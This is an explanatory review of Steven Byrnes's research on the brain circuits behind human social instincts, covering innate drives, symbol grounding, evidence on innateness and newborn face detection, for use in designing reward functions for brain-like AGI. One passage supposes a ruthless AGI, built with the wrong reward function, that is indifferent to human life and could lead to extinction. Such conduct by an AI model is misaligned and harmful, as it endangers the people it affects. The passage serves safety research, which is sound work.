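# Reverse-engineering the brain circuits behind human social instincts for use in AGI

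## What the project sets out to explain

Human social instincts are the inborn reactions and drives behind compassion, friendship, spite, the sense of fairness and much else in social life. They help to make a friend's good news pleasant and a colleague's contempt painful. Nobody yet knows how the underlying brain circuits work in enough detail for an engineer to build something similar. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has spent several years trying to find out. He is doing this because people may some day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind) that learns and wants things the way a brain does, and someone would then have to write the code that determines what it wants.

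*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) illustrates the problem with an everyday example. Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, and you feel a small rush of pleasure. If Jun had named Fang instead, you might have felt awkward, or nothing at all. The two sentences sound nearly alike, and much the same parts of the brain process them. Your reactions differ because of what you know about Xiu and Fang, all of which you learned during your life. Yet Byrnes thinks the pleasure of being liked is inborn. If so, some genetically specified circuit must have reacted to a fact about Xiu, even though the genes contain no information about Xiu.

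### Reward functions and innate drives

Byrnes frames the question in terms of reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function. For a chess program, the programmer can write it in a single line that gives plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The program then learns openings, sacrifices and endgames from practice.

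In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes brains as having a reward function too, with built-in rules that pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are good or bad. Each of these is an innate drive, which acts as one term in the reward function.

It takes a lot of learning to turn an innate drive into a desire as people experience it. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), classes brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the system learns a model of the world and uses it to predict where its actions would lead. "Actor-critic" means that one component proposes actions and another scores them, having learned from past rewards which kinds turn out well. When a child tastes cake for the first time, an innate reaction to sugar supplies a reward, and the critic raises its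 score for the thoughts that came just before the bite. After a few slices, the mere idea of cake scores well, and the child, who has learned where the cake is kept, drags a chair to the cupboard. Byrnes uses the word "valence" for the brain's running score of how good or bad the current thought or situation is.

Animals get rewards for things that tend to lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and exploration, and the mix differs between species. Evolution could not have made survival or reproduction itself the reward. As the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in an Asterisk magazine essay, an animal that had to learn from such a signal would already be dead or have failed to mate.

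Some of these rewards take a lot of computation. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. The bird's brain has to use its memory to work out how close a note came, because nothing in the outside world corresponds to that closeness. Marblestone takes this as evidence that a reward function can draw on learned material, and any reward for being liked would have to do the same.

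In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function. On this view, a campaigner's wish for prison reform traces back, through everything the person has learned, to innate drives, some of them social, rather than to a brain circuit specifically for prison reform.

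### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

To locate the reward function, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem is mainly the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks these regions start life with more or less random connections and learn from scratch, somewhat as an artificial neural network does. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. He thinks these regions run specific logic set by the genome and contain the innate drives.

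The hypothalamus is about the size of an almond and sits at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Together they regulate breathing, heartbeat, body temperature, hunger and thirst. In laboratory animals, stimulating certain hypothalamic cells can trigger mating or attack.

Hunger is a clear example of what Byrnes means by genetically specified logic. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post in a series he began publishing in 2022, describes a distinct group of hypothalamic neurons that seem to follow a short list of instructions. If the body is undernourished, they produce the feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and lower fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects to find similar small circuits behind social drives.

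Work on mice makes this more plausible. Marblestone cites a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and drive a mouse to seek company. Another, from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, found a circuit that combines the animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. These experiments show that the hypothalamus takes part in social motivation in rodents. They do not show whether anything in the hypothalamus responds to a thought as abstract as "she admires me", which the human case requires.

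Marblestone also draws on a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution had built many special-purpose rules into those regions and left the cortex as general learning tissue. The evidence is indirect because a count of cell types does not show what the cells compute.

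Researchers dispute how strict the division is. Psychologists in the nativist tradition hold that the cortex contains inborn machinery for particular tasks such as language. Ellis and Solms, in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, take a position close to Byrnes's and argue that development and genetics rule out innate cognitive modules in the neocortex. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes's view, describes the difference as one of degree, since the steering regions keep some ability to rewire throughout life, but far less than the neocortex.

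### The symbol grounding problem

If the division is right, the project has to explain how patterns in the Learning Subsystem trigger the right social drives in the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem holds everything a person understands about the world, in a form that isn't fixed in advance. Byrnes compares it to an enormous table of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One of those patterns represents Xiu in a particular person's brain, but another person's brain would use different neurons, and most brains have no pattern for Xiu at all. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of Xiu, cuteness or compliments.

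Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols inside a thinking system come to connect with the things they stand for. In Byrnes's version, the symbols are learned concepts, and he asks how innate circuits can react to them when the genome could not have labeled them in advance.

Fear of spiders is a mild version of the problem, because skittering things look and move alike, and a crude visual detector in the brainstem can pick them out fairly accurately. Insults have no such common feature. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark may be polite in tone and contain no rude words. To take offence, you need to know English, something about politics and something about Rita, and to notice what she left unsaid.

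Byrnes rejects two simple explanations of how the relevant neurons get connected to a social drive: that the genome wires them, and that the brain learns the connection. The genome can't pick out the neurons that represent Rita's opinion of you, because they took on that role during your lifetime. At most, it can determine roughly which region of cortex handles sounds and which handles sights, which doesn't help distinguish Xiu's approval from Fang's. Learning needs a signal that indicates when the learner has got it right. For a circuit to learn that Rita's remark was a slight, something in the brain must already register, at least some of the time, that a slight has occurred, and how it does so still needs explaining.

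Byrnes also grants that one could conclude that no solution exists and that the brain does not learn its concepts from scratch after all. Someone who believes in inborn concepts of other minds may find this conclusion natural. Byrnes thinks a solution does exist, built from small learned components that predict innate signals and from brief echoes of other people's feelings. The difficulty of the puzzle therefore depends on how strict the two-part division is. If some social concepts come partly prepared in the cortex, the genome's task is easier and the circuits might look quite different from the ones he proposes.

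### What would count as an answer

Byrnes's ideal explanation of human social instincts would be legible pseudocode, a set of instructions in ordinary words that a programmer could turn into a working program. It would have to fit how people behave and feel, make sense as a product of evolution, and come with an account of how neurons carry it out.

He offers a deliberately crude example for envy: if I am not happy, and I become aware that someone else is happy, then issue a negative reward. The rule is specific enough to predict that another person's happiness should hurt less when one is happy oneself. But it leaves the grounding problem unsolved, because it does not specify how a circuit would detect that someone else is happy. Such a rule is acceptable only if every term refers to something that a hypothalamic circuit could plausibly receive as an input.

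Many familiar explanations of social behaviour fall short of this standard. "People seek status because high-status ancestors left more children" may well be true, but it doesn't describe a mechanism in the brain. A brain scan can show that a region becomes active when people receive praise, but not what the region computes. Neither gives a programmer enough to write code. The standard also makes a theory easier to refute, since pseudocode that matches the behaviour can still be wrong if no neurons in the brain carry it out.

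### Why designers of AGI would want one

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could give it whatever reward function they liked. Byrnes regards this choice as by far their most important opportunity to influence whether the AGI comes to care about people. Nobody knows which reward function would be right, and he argues that a wrong one would make the AGI callously indifferent to whether its programmers or anybody else lived or died.

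Humans are the only known case in which a reward function sometimes produces care for others. Byrnes reasons that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that it is worth finding out where people's better motives come from. This argument supports studying human drives much more than copying them, and Byrnes himself warns against slavish copying. The same drives also produce bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. They operate in creatures who grow up in human bodies, in a human culture and at human speed, and an AGI would share none of those conditions by default. Byrnes wants to understand the drives well enough to judge which parts to keep, change or leave out.

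Brain-like AGI does not exist. The 2026 notes start from a hypothetical situation in which a group has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, is running a powerful but ruthless system in a research setting, and asks Byrnes what reward function to write. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction and treats the work as preparation for a bad case.

Whether anyone will ever face that situation depends on what kind of AI reaches general intelligence. Today's leading systems are large language models, which begin by learning to predict human text. Byrnes believes that this approach will not reach general intelligence and that developers will end up with something closer to the brain's design. In the title of a July 2026 post, he wrote that language models are still "mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL" (reinforcement learning). Many AI researchers think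 large enough language models will suffice. If they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain could still be correct as neuroscience, but Marblestone concedes that it would have little to offer AI safety.

### The people and the record so far

Byrnes dates his interest in the problem to 2019, when he first took up neuroscience as a way into AGI safety. In 2022 he published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts. Posts two to seven describe his picture of the brain, and the rest apply it to AGI. He stated the grounding problem in full in the thirteenth post, but admitted there that he had no well-researched answer and could only suggest a direction.

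The 2024 article was his first attempt at an actual circuit. He called the division into two subsystems "rock-solid", but his confidence fell as the article went on, and he described his account of particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Readers may want to be less confident than he is about the two subsystems, because that part includes the claim that nativists reject. In 2025 he followed up with essays that compare the proposed circuit with everyday experience.

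A revised version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared on 27 May 2026. The 26-page paper renames one of the central components and reworks the account of how the brain reads other people's feelings. The notes on AGI followed on 8 July 2026. They are the first long attempt to apply the theory to a machine's reward function, and Byrnes describes their ideas as new to him and in great need of scrutiny.

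He is not quite alone in this. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions (training signals that a learner tries to minimize, the opposite of rewards) for different parts of the cortex. He now argues that AI research has largely mastered two of its ingredients, network architecture and learning rules, but has neglected the third, training signals, where he expects neuroscience to be most useful. He also names Beren Millidge as another of the few researchers who connect this picture of the brain with AI alignment. He sees considerable overlap with the AGI design proposed by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and with Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*.

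Byrnes has published the theory as forum posts and preprints, without peer review. These include the 2022 series, which also exists as a preprint, and the 2026 revision of the social-instincts article. Marblestone's essay is a magazine piece by an admirer, who still calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years. Established laboratories ran the experiments on loneliness, mating and cell types without setting out to test Byrnes's proposal, so their findings would stand even if his circuits turned out to be wrong.

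## Separating innate drives from learned behaviour

Nearly everyone scratches an itch with their fingernails, but only the itch is innate, and people learn the scratching for themselves. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses this example, and anyone looking for social instincts has to distinguish what is innate from what is learned in guilt, envy and the rest. Neuroscientists who mistake a learned behaviour for an innate one will look for a circuit that doesn't exist. An engineer who wrongly assumes that compassion is learned might leave it out of a reward function, expecting an AGI to pick it up from experience.

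The word "innate" is ambiguous. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, recounts the philosopher Paul Griffiths's complaint that people use it for traits that develop the same way in many environments, traits that the whole species shares, and traits that are evolutionary adaptations. Many traits fit one of these descriptions but not another. Carruthers keeps the word but uses it to mean "unlearned", and he treats Griffiths's properties as evidence of innateness. He also warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable". Bitter tastes, for example, are unpleasant from the start, but people still come to enjoy them.

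### Tests of innateness

Even abilities that newborns seem to have can be hard to classify as innate. Some psychologists reported that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but this has been disputed for decades because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, criticises two respected books for repeating the imitation claim as fact. Even when a behaviour is real, he asks whether the infant has already learned it. A three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of practice, and learning may start in the womb.

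A behaviour that appears early isn't necessarily innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz attributed chicks' pecking to instinct, but his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. A late start doesn't show that a drive is learned either, since sexual desire emerges years after birth. Carruthers admits that telling maturation from learning is extremely hard at present.

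With animals, researchers can withhold the relevant experience. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp housed 15-day-old rats with their mother and peers, with peers only, or alone. They moved all the rats to single cages at 24 days and later watched them play in pairs raised the same way. The isolated rats engaged in rough-and-tumble play as often as the others. This is good evidence that rats don't need to learn from playmates to want to play, though the isolated pups had presumably spent their first two weeks in a litter.

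The results of cross-cultural studies depend heavily on how the experimenter puts the question. The psychologist Paul Ekman told stories about emotions to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. Lisa Feldman Barrett's group asked the Himba of Namibia to sort a stack of photographs into piles. Byrnes compares the two methods in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. If people beat chance on Ekman's task, facial expressions can't be pure convention, but his stories may have taught participants the English category "anger". When people don't sort the photographs into six neat piles, it may be because emotions and faces don't match one to one in their minds, or because they saw no reason to sort by expression. Both sides have therefore been able to claim that the evidence supports them.

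People can also mistake a trait for a universal one because everyone around them has it. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed people in 16 societies the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers from the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

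Related species are most informative when researchers can observe the circuit itself, as with the loneliness circuits in mice. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. Byrnes suggests that the Arabian babbler, a bird, may have something like the human drive to be admired, but the bird and mammal lineages split over 300 million years ago and could have developed similar behaviour through different mechanisms.

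Byrnes also points out that blind babies smile without coaching, when one would expect them to. Blindness rules out copying by sight, but not other ways of learning. These babies can still hear and feel how their parents respond, and a warm response to an early smile could reward it.

Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. *The heritability of human values* uses it as evidence against theories in which experience builds most of what people care about. But heritability measures differences, so a drive that everyone had to the same degree would have a heritability of zero. A value can also be heritable without an innate circuit for it. For example, genes for a calm temperament might lead a child towards certain friends, and so towards certain opinions.

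Byrnes argues that the craving for admiration is innate because it differs a lot between people and seems nearly absent in some psychopaths. This reminds him of how people differ in sensitivity to pain or hunger, whereas he expects a learned behaviour to be much the same in everyone. The argument looks weak, since people learn their languages and musical tastes, and those differ enormously.

A behaviour that changes with experience is not necessarily learned in the sense that matters here. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because of a change in its hypothalamus. Byrnes treats this as a counter built into an innate circuit, perhaps with a single adjustable number.

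### Life without a cortex

Removing the cortex is a more direct test, because it takes away most of what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats and later let them play in pairs. The rats pinned each other about half as often as normal rats, and for less time. Their play was otherwise essentially normal, and was just as vigorous when measured with an electronic platform. So the urge to play, and much of the ability, can survive without a cortex.

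The result doesn't show that the urge to play originates in the hypothalamus or brainstem. *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play* attributes the motivation to a circuit that includes the hypothalamus, amygdala and striatum, and Byrnes counts the last two among the parts of the brain that learn. Also, when an animal loses its cortex at birth, the rest of its brain has time to reorganise.

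Children with hydranencephaly are the nearest human equivalent. Fluid fills most of the space where their cerebral hemispheres would be, often because the arteries that supply the hemispheres closed before birth. Many die within a year, but some live for years or even decades. According to Scientific American, at least a few smile, laugh and cry, can tell familiar people from strangers, and prefer some kinds of music to others.

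Much of the behavioural evidence comes from Bjorn Merker. Merker (2007) uses it in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* as part of an argument that the upper brainstem can support consciousness. His account, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, describes four hours of video he filmed during a week with five families at Disney World, and more than 26,000 emails from a parents' support group. Aleman (2014), who worked with Merker on a later survey of caregivers, accepts that all evidence about these children's inner states must be indirect. Parents know their children better than a visiting doctor does, but they also have strong reasons to interpret a smile as meaningful.

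The damage is also often incomplete. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the cortex, may survive, and that the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the cerebellum usually do. This matters for the claim about strangers because children have to learn who their family are. If these children do recognise people, some learning tissue must still be working.

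The test hardly applies to the more intellectual emotions. Guilt over a broken promise requires remembering the promise and having some idea of the other person's disappointment. A child without a cortex would presumably not feel it, even if the hypothalamus contained a working circuit for guilt, because nothing would trigger the circuit. So a behaviour's survival after the loss of the cortex is evidence that it has an innate basis, but its disappearance is little evidence either way.

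### What fits in a genome

Some writers try to settle the matter by comparing the information in the genome with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. With four possible letters, each carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Just one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the size of the genome. A full wiring list would also have to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse. Identifying one neuron among some 86 billion takes about 36 bits, which brings the list to around 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the genome.

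Small animals have genomes large enough to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so recording which ones connect to which takes only about 91,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls the human limit the "genomic bottleneck". *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019) summarises his argument that a complex animal's genome has to contain rules for wiring, which would be expected to produce repeating patterns. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* describes how his group later tried the idea on artificial neural networks. They compressed the networks' connections into a much smaller set of rules, and networks grown from those rules could perform well before any training.

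So the numbers rule out any theory that needs the genome to specify the adult cortex synapse by synapse, but they don't show that the brain learns most of what it does. Zador concludes nearly the opposite, writing in his lecture slides that the brain "comes mostly prepackaged". Byrnes accepts the same numbers but thinks more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch.

The genome's storage limit constrains innate drives even less. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Five thousand lines of 50 characters each would take up 250 kilobytes, about one three-thousandth of the genome. Even if only 1% of the genome were available, those lines would fit 30 times over, so storage doesn't limit the number of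 social drives.

The genome is only loosely comparable to a computer file. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) disputes that the genome is a blueprint or an algorithm. If this is right, the number of base pairs is a poor guide to what a developing embryo can build.

### Rival accounts of what is inborn

Jaak Panksepp, who ran the rat experiments, proposed seven basic emotional systems, all below the cortex and shared by mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. His best evidence is that electrical stimulation at the right spots produces whole, organised patterns of emotional behaviour, and that animals will work to turn the stimulation on at some spots and off at others. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the theories that follow. Panksepp's list doesn't include guilt or envy, because he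 thought such feelings came from the basic systems interacting with learning and thought.

Barrett rejects the idea that emotions come in inborn kinds. On her account, the brain can regulate the body from birth and produce feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up. It then learns concepts such as "anger" from the surrounding culture and uses them to predict and make sense of those feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review Barrett wrote with four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The Paul Ekman Group replies that Darwin and his successors claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions.

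Byrnes thinks the two sides are mostly talking about different things. He thinks laughter and genuine smiles come from innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the concept of happiness is learned. Similarly, everybody has the bulge of muscle at the base of the thumb, whether or not their language has a word for it. Barrett accepts some innate behaviours, including vomiting, freezing and fainting. But a concept can change the thing it describes, which a word for a muscle can't do. Learning that bereaved people get sleepy, for example, may make someone sleepy after a death. Byrnes allows for this, since he thinks learned predictions feed back into the innate circuits.

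Evolutionary psychologists attribute more of human reasoning to innate mechanisms. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people have an innate module for detecting cheats. Their evidence came from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail the abstract version, but many succeed when the rule concerns people who take a benefit without meeting the requirements for it. Critics reply that a lifetime of dealing with rules and permissions could explain the difference.

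Carruthers supports the general idea with the Saharan desert ant, which keeps a running tally of direction and distance as it wanders in search of food, then walks almost straight home across featureless sand. The ant is learning, but with a system built for one job. He thinks humans have such systems for language, understanding other minds and absorbing culture, along with innate "tribal" motivations. If he is right that we have one for understanding other minds, the symbol grounding problem gets easier.

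In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes uses reading as a model for the human mind. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a module for reading. Yet skilled readers develop a patch of cortex that specialises in words, and damage to it can impair reading while leaving other abilities largely intact. Heyes thinks children learn to imitate and to understand other minds from the people around them, just as they learn to read. She cites deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. They did badly on tests of recognising another person's false belief, and improved when they acquired such signs later in life.

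Heyes proposes a fairly modest set of inborn traits: a more sociable temperament than other apes have, a bias towards faces and voices, and powerful general learning. Her theory mainly concerns how people understand one another, and much of it could be true even if people also have innate social drives. Byrnes responds to the stronger idea, that culture supplies kindness too, by arguing that every child grows up knowing that meanness is possible. People choose to be kind because they want to, and that desire must have a source.

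Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similarly short list by a different argument. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he takes the symbol grounding problem as a reason to think that no genetically built circuit can detect when someone is thinking about death, family or a person of higher status. He accepts that the genome could build a cute-face detector, since the nerve cells from the eye are in predictable places. He rejects the possibility that concepts end up in roughly the same part of every cortex, because people born blind have a very differently organised cortex and still care about other people. He first put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at under 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation and lowered it to 3% after reading about Lehrman's criticisms.

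In the comments under Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell argues that evolution solved the problem with crude stand-ins. For example, a newly hatched chick has a simple circuit that responds to large, nearby, moving things. These are usually its mother, so the circuit can train a much more precise learned detector for her. This explains why chicks sometimes attach themselves to a human, and Cannell sees anger at inanimate objects as a similar misfire. Turner replies that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting never faced the hard version of the problem. He asks what could stand in for "someone is cheating me". Cannell suggests stand-ins for other people's feelings, such as facial expressions, pupil size and tone of voice, but being cheated has no obvious look or sound, and the exchange leaves Turner's question open.

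Cannell's own list of important innate motives contains only curiosity, altruism and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest achievable value of I(A; S′), the mutual information between the agent's actions A and the later state of the world S′. It is zero for a child whose actions make no difference, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits for a child who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes. Other people are among the most useful things to influence, so on this view a child who wants empowerment will come to want status without a separate drive for it. Cannell thinks drives such as hunger and thirst are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain.

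As a counterexample, Byrnes says he would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do much more for him. If he wanted only influence, he should prefer the official's admiration. Cannell could reply that people learn early on that admiration from famous people tends to be useful, and then overgeneralise. Evidence from small children might decide between these explanations. Byrnes says they crave admiration from a remarkably young age, when it brings them no benefit they could notice, but he presents this as something parents will recognise and cites no study.

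Byrnes takes a position between these two. He agrees with Turner that the genome can't label learned concepts, and with Panksepp that specific drives are located below the cortex, though in *Social drives 1* he expects dozens of them rather than seven. Several familiar motives may share a circuit. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* derives compassion, spite and the wish to be liked from the same one. *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* connects that wish to status, and *Social drives 2* connects a reward for approval to the enforcement of norms. The danger is that he can always propose a new circuit to explain a new behaviour, though his demand for pseudocode limits this somewhat.

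Animal evidence strongly supports innate drives for play and separation distress. There is little comparable evidence for guilt, envy and status-seeking in humans, and the choice between these theories still depends mostly on which assumptions about the cortex one finds believable. The table applies each theory to five social motives. None of the theorists included has made such a table, so a question mark shows where an entry extends a theorist's general position to a motive they may not have discussed.

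| Account | Compassion | Guilt | Envy | Status-seeking | Norm-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | Innate: care system. Learned: whom it covers. | Innate: separation distress? Learned: the idea of having done wrong. | Innate: rage? Learned: the comparison. | Innate: seeking and play? Learned: the local ranking. | Innate: separation distress? Learned: the norms. |
| Barrett | Innate: pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Learned: the concept of compassion. | Innate: unpleasant feeling. Learned: the concept of guilt. | Innate: unpleasant feeling. Learned: the concept of envy. | Innate: bodily regulation? Learned: what status is. | Innate: bodily regulation? Learned: the norms and why they matter. |
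| Evolutionary psychology | Innate: concern for kin and partners. Learned: who they are. | Innate: urge to repair an exchange. Learned: what counts as harm. | Innate: comparison with rivals. Learned: which goods matter. | Innate: desire for rank. Learned: what earns it. | Innate: detection of cheats. Learned: local rules. |
| Heyes | Innate: sociable temperament. Learned: understanding what others feel. | Innate: general unease? Learned: nearly everything else. | Innate: wanting rewards? Learned: comparison with others. | Innate: pleasure in company? Learned: rank and its uses. | Innate: sociable temperament? Learned: the norms and how to apply them. |
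| Turner | Innate: simple rewards, such as for cute faces. Learned: caring about people. | Innate: simple rewards? Learned: guilt itself. | Innate: simple rewards? Learned: envy itself. | Innate: simple rewards. Learned: any sense of who ranks higher. | Innate: simple rewards. Learned: the wish to punish cheats. |
| Cannell | Innate: altruism. Learned: models of other people. | Innate: altruism? Learned: whom one has hurt. | Innate: urge to punish? Learned: the comparison. | Innate: empowerment. Learned: status as a means to it. | Innate: urge to punish wrongdoers. Learned: what is wrong. |
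| Byrnes | Innate: reward when a friend feels good. Learned: who is a friend. | Innate: displeasure when a friend disapproves of oneself. Learned: what they disapprove of. | Innate: displeasure at another's happiness, in a crude sketch. Learned: who is happy and why. | Innate: drive to feel liked and admired. Learned: what wins admiration. | Innate: reward for approval. Learned: what others approve of. |

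## Finding the innate detectors of faces and gaze

Even Turner, who doubts that the genome can pick out learned concepts, accepts that it could build a detector for faces. Byrnes's theory depends on such detectors, because the process it describes begins when an innate circuit reacts to another person's presence. He is confident that nearly every animal has some, since nearly every animal treats its own species differently when mating, fighting, herding or raising young.

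### What an innate detector is

An innate visual detector is a filter that the genome builds and that responds to a simple combination of blobs, contrast and movement. It is much cruder than an image classifier, which learns to tell dog breeds apart by adjusting millions of connections on labelled photographs. On Byrnes's account, the brainstem's spider detector fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses a venomous spider that has an odd shape and sits still. Studying zoology doesn't correct these mistakes, because the filter doesn't change as the person's understanding grows.

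A filter for faces might respond to two dark patches side by side above a third, all on a paler oval. It would sometimes react to an electrical socket, and it would miss a person facing away. If the filter only turns the eyes towards the object, a false alarm results in nothing worse than an unnecessary glance.

Many researchers place the face filter in the superior colliculus, one of a pair of small bumps at the top of the brainstem. The colliculus contains a map of the visual field and helps direct the eyes. It receives about 10% of the fibres from the eye, according to *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2024). Most of the fibres go to a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which passes their signals to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head.

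According to a popular hypothesis, which the review *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) partly supports, the colliculus sends signals about faces to the pulvinar, a region of the thalamus, which passes them to the amygdala. This route would bypass the visual cortex, so it could be fast and could work in newborns, whose cortex is still immature. In Byrnes's terms, it would carry an innate signal from the Steering Subsystem to the Learning Subsystem. He isn't certain about the colliculus and mentions the parabigeminal nucleus, a small neighbouring region, as another possible site.

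### Newborns and fetuses

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a blank or either of two scrambled faces. The babies had not yet seen a real face, so the researchers suggested that the response was unlearned.

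Psychologists mostly ignored this result, partly because other laboratories had found no preference for faces in one-month-olds. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a more careful repeat with 24 newborns, whose average age was 37 minutes. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter shuffled three head-shaped cards and moved each one slowly to the side. The cards had identical backs, so she couldn't tell which one she was showing. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Adding features to the blank increased tracking by 19 degrees, and putting them in the right places added another 8. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, 1991) reports a second replication in a different maternity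 hospital.

They also found that the babies' extra tracking of faces declined during the second month. When Morton and Johnson measured how long babies looked at still pictures, five-week-olds showed no preference, ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and 12 of 15 nineteen-week-olds looked at it least. A preference that babies learned gradually should not disappear and come back, so Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. The first, CONSPEC, is an innate outline of a face that directs the newborn's attention. The second, CONLERN, learns what faces look like and starts to affect looking at about two months. Researchers had already proposed a similar pair of mechanisms for imprinting in chicks.

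Not every laboratory got the same result. Maurer and Young (1983) found that newborns' eyes followed a face further than a badly scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one, and head turns did not differ. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, showed 33 newborns less than two days old the same facial features in different arrangements. The babies followed all the arrangements equally far, except for features in a line, which they followed less far. So newborns reliably follow patterns more than blanks, but the additional effect of arranging a face correctly is small enough that a change of method or comparison pattern can hide it.

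In *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) tested 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy to rule out learning after birth. They shone three red dots through the mother's abdomen and moved them sideways, away from the fetus's line of sight, five times with two dots above one, like a face, and five times inverted. They counted head turns on ultrasound. On average, the fetuses turned towards the face-like pattern 1.14 times out of five and towards the inverted one 0.52 times. The difference was statistically significant, though the fetuses usually didn't turn towards either pattern. The researchers accept that patterned light reaching the womb may have helped to form the preference.

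Anne Scheel and colleagues objected to the statistical choices, the assumptions about fetal behaviour and the treatment of light. The critics thought body tissue might have blurred the triangle into an egg-shaped blob, according to The Daily Beast's *The Viral Fetuses Recognize Faces Theory Is Wrong*. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Scheel et al*, stood by their conclusions. They estimated that each dot spreads into a patch about 12 millimetres wide after passing through 30 millimetres of tissue.

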